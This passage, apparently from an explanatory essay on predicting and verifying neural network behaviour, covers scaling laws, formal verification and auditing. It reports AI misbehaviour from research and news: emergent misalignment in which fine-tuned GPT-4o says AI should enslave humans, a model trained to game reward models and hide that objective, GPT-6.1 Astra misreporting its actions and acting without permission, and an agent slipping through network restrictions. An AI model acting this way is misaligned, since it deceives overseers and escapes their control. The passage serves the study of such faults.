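For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, this gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Other researchers later argued for somewhat different constants, but the general method works well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

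Perplexity, a related measure, is e^L. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, so the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggested in November 2026 that developers use perplexity, alongside other tests, in setting common limits on how capable models may become.

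The loss is a poor guide to rare behaviour, because it is an average. Suppose a fault affects one piece of text in a million and adds 10 to the loss there. The average rises by only 0.00001, which nobody would notice.

An engineer can guarantee more through the architecture. If the door network's last step turns its result z into a waiting time of

10 + 8·tanh(z) seconds,

the doors always wait between 2 and 18 seconds, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. She can prove this before training starts, and the proof holds for any parameters the optimiser might find. Like the default answers that Melo and colleagues suggested, the last step makes part of the behaviour independent of the rest of the network. But it doesn't establish that slow passengers will get the longer times.

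The choice of training data also has predictable effects. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked much of that knowledge, and resisted attempts to restore it by training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use the information if somebody supplied it in a question. So knowing what was in the data gave good grounds for claims about what the models had learned, but weaker grounds for claims about what they could help someone do.

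Reading a model's training data isn't always enough to predict its behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. A reviewer reading the lists would have seen only numbers. The effect generally did not appear when the two models started from different base models, so a record of which model wrote the lists would have been more useful to the reviewer than the lists themselves.

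### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying effect by accident. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Then they asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

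On a selected set of questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, for example, and gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. In the version of their paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, they reported rates as high as 50 per cent.

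In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. Someone who checked only the code in the two datasets would have found no difference.

Before publishing, the team also asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list of possible results that included the real ones. The respondents rated the real results highly surprising, particularly the hostility to humans. They didn't know which results were real, so hindsight couldn't influence their ratings, which makes this better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they would have guessed. The ratings suggest that experts who knew the data, the objective and the base model would not have foreseen the behaviour.

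The effect follows regularities that researchers can study. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the values a model calculates internally as it reads a question. They could partly predict from the values before fine-tuning how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to see if the model could learn the narrow task without the broad harm, but found no strong case of a run with better general behaviour and a similar or lower loss.

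Once the makers of a model know that a type of fine-tuning is dangerous, they may be able to forecast which questions will cause trouble. But they need some models that have already gone wrong to learn how the internal values relate to the scores.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Makers can't always predict a fault, but their records may help them find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the training to investigate the model.

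The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. It also began to exploit others it had only read about, which is evidence that it had acquired a general tendency to seek high scores. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

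The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams used several methods, including searching the data and studying features inside the model. Amodei, who describes the exercise briefly, says interpretability tools helped some of them.

This is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample, and since the three successful ones had both the parameters and the data, we can't tell which mattered more. The task was also easier than a real audit, because the teams knew that someone might have planted a fault and the data contained documents that described the flaws in plain language. By contrast, Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples contained no statement about enslaving humans for an auditor to find.

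In a follow-up, Marks and colleagues, who already knew the model's hidden objective, tried eight methods of finding it. One method needed neither the model's parameters nor its training data. They had the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's, and the text sometimes revealed the objective, because they had trained the model to conceal it only when writing the assistant's side.

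Later in 2025, other researchers at Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent. It identified the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find. An auditor may then have to rely on knowing who trained the network and how.

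### Proving something about a network

The undecidability theorems rule out methods that must work for every program, so they don't prevent people from verifying a single trained network. An ordinary network of fixed size always finishes running. Nanda's addition network has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone could check them all without understanding the trigonometry it uses to add.

Most networks have far too many inputs for that. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds that hold for a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks use a step called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so that ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Consider a network that computes

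f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that f(x) is never above 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which isn't good enough. The bound is loose because the two terms can't both be large. If we split the range at 0, one term is 0 in each half and the sum is at most 1. That proves the claim for the whole range.

A verifier checking a network with n ReLUs may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of ReLUs being on or off. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

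One of those problems is called 3-SAT. It asks whether a set of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" can all be true together. A ReLU network can express it as follows:

1. Let each xᵢ be a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For the clause above, compute max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these results. Then y₁ reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true.
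4. For each variable, compute max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), which is 0 if xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum.

As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers test verifiers on networks built from 3-SAT problems because they know the correct answers in advance. Deciding whether any input to such a network gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 solves the 3-SAT problem it was built from.

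Katz and colleagues' result is about the worst case, and they verified useful networks in the same paper. Their main example was a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Checking a property took anywhere from seconds to days. The 2026 competition still used these networks, but allowed each verifier only 116 seconds per property.

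Eleven teams took part in that competition, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks entered ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network entered. The competition's image-recognising transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, had only about 70,000 parameters because their designers had used fewer layers to make verification possible.

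Some of the properties concerned whether a network controlling a small drone would keep it stable, or whether a network's plan for a power grid respected the limits of the lines. Many concerned robustness, which means that a network gives the same answer for every image close to a given one. In the main part of the competition, the best verifier settled 3,164 questions, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

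Verifiers also need checking. Eight of the thirteen in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample, and the winner had one such case. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. They also had to decide what to do when rounding affected the result, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but real computers round. Relying on any proof about a network therefore means trusting that the software is correct and that rounding doesn't invalidate the result.

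Developers can make proof easier by training for it, much as Dijkstra wanted programmers to write programs with a proof in mind. They add a penalty to the loss for networks on which simple bounds give poor worst-case results. One network trained in this way classified 83.5 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, the best verifier could prove that the network would still be right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6 per cent. When the permitted change was 8 steps, a similar network classified 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for only 35.5 per cent. Networks trained only for accuracy often classify more than 95 per cent of the same photographs correctly, so training for proof greatly reduces accuracy.

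A robustness proof also covers only images close to one particular image. Nobody has a specification of "photograph of a cat" that would let a verifier prove that a network recognises cats in general. People often train a network because they can't specify exactly what they want, which also leaves them without an exact property to prove.

The competition's language tasks show one way around this and its limits. Their designers used a large model to turn a sentence and several rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists. Verifiers then tried to prove that a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, put every point in the box in the right class, such as "asks whether it is talking to a robot". But such a proof doesn't check the large model that produced the numbers, and it doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box.

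### Using explanations in proofs and estimates

Understanding the procedure inside a network might reduce the computation needed for proofs about its behaviour. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this with small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, checking every input means running the network on about 16.8 million (64⁴) lists. If someone can show that the network concentrates on the largest number and copies it, a proof can deal separately with how strongly it concentrates and how well it copies, which takes far fewer steps.

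"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for small networks trained, from 151 random starting points, to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But the explanations ignored small irregularities in the parameters, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst way. The paper identifies the build-up of such errors as a main obstacle to extending the method. Its results support the view that knowing the reasons for a system's behaviour helps to verify it, but only on a task that a programmer could do in one line of code.

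Other researchers have tried to estimate how often a network will do something rare, instead of seeking certainty about its behaviour. Ordinary testing would need too many samples, so Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) compared two other methods on small language models. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to cases too rare to observe. Both beat plain sampling, but the search did better, so studying a network's internals more closely isn't yet the best way to make these estimates.

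### A fault that testing found

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on what went wrong. In internal tests, the model was less reliable than the previous version at describing what it had done. It was also more likely to continue with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe.

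OpenAI had the parameters and presumably a detailed record of the training, but it learned of these faults by testing, and afterwards it still planned to investigate their cause. The model had improved at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it is hard to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits, and spoke of a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Developers could have foreseen from their choice of objective that more persistence might cause trouble, but they needed tests to find out how much.

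On 28 September, the day the news appeared, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI wants developers to document safety in a structured way before they continue a large run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a grader scores what a model does and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

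Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review the training data by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders so that models lose marks for cheating. They should also check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The blogger thezvi adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that senior staff must approve each run, and that developers must look for the root cause of any misaligned behaviour.

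Knowing how a model was trained can give developers grounds to trust evidence about its behaviour. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI says that the automated graders used in training should not have access to this reasoning. If the score doesn't depend on the reasoning, training doesn't directly reward the model for making it look innocent, so the reasoning is more trustworthy evidence. Developers know this from the training setup, without inspecting the model's parameters. The argument isn't conclusive, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the actions, and rewarding one can change the other.

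OpenAI calls safety cases a goal to build towards. It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Much of the plan depends on what surrounds the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research, the company therefore runs models in sandboxes, which are closed environments with no live internet connection, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The same kind of separation keeps games on the lift's screen away from the motor. People can design and check such a barrier without knowing which procedure a model's parameters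 carry out, as long as they have thought of every way through it. In September, according to Digital Trends, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions.
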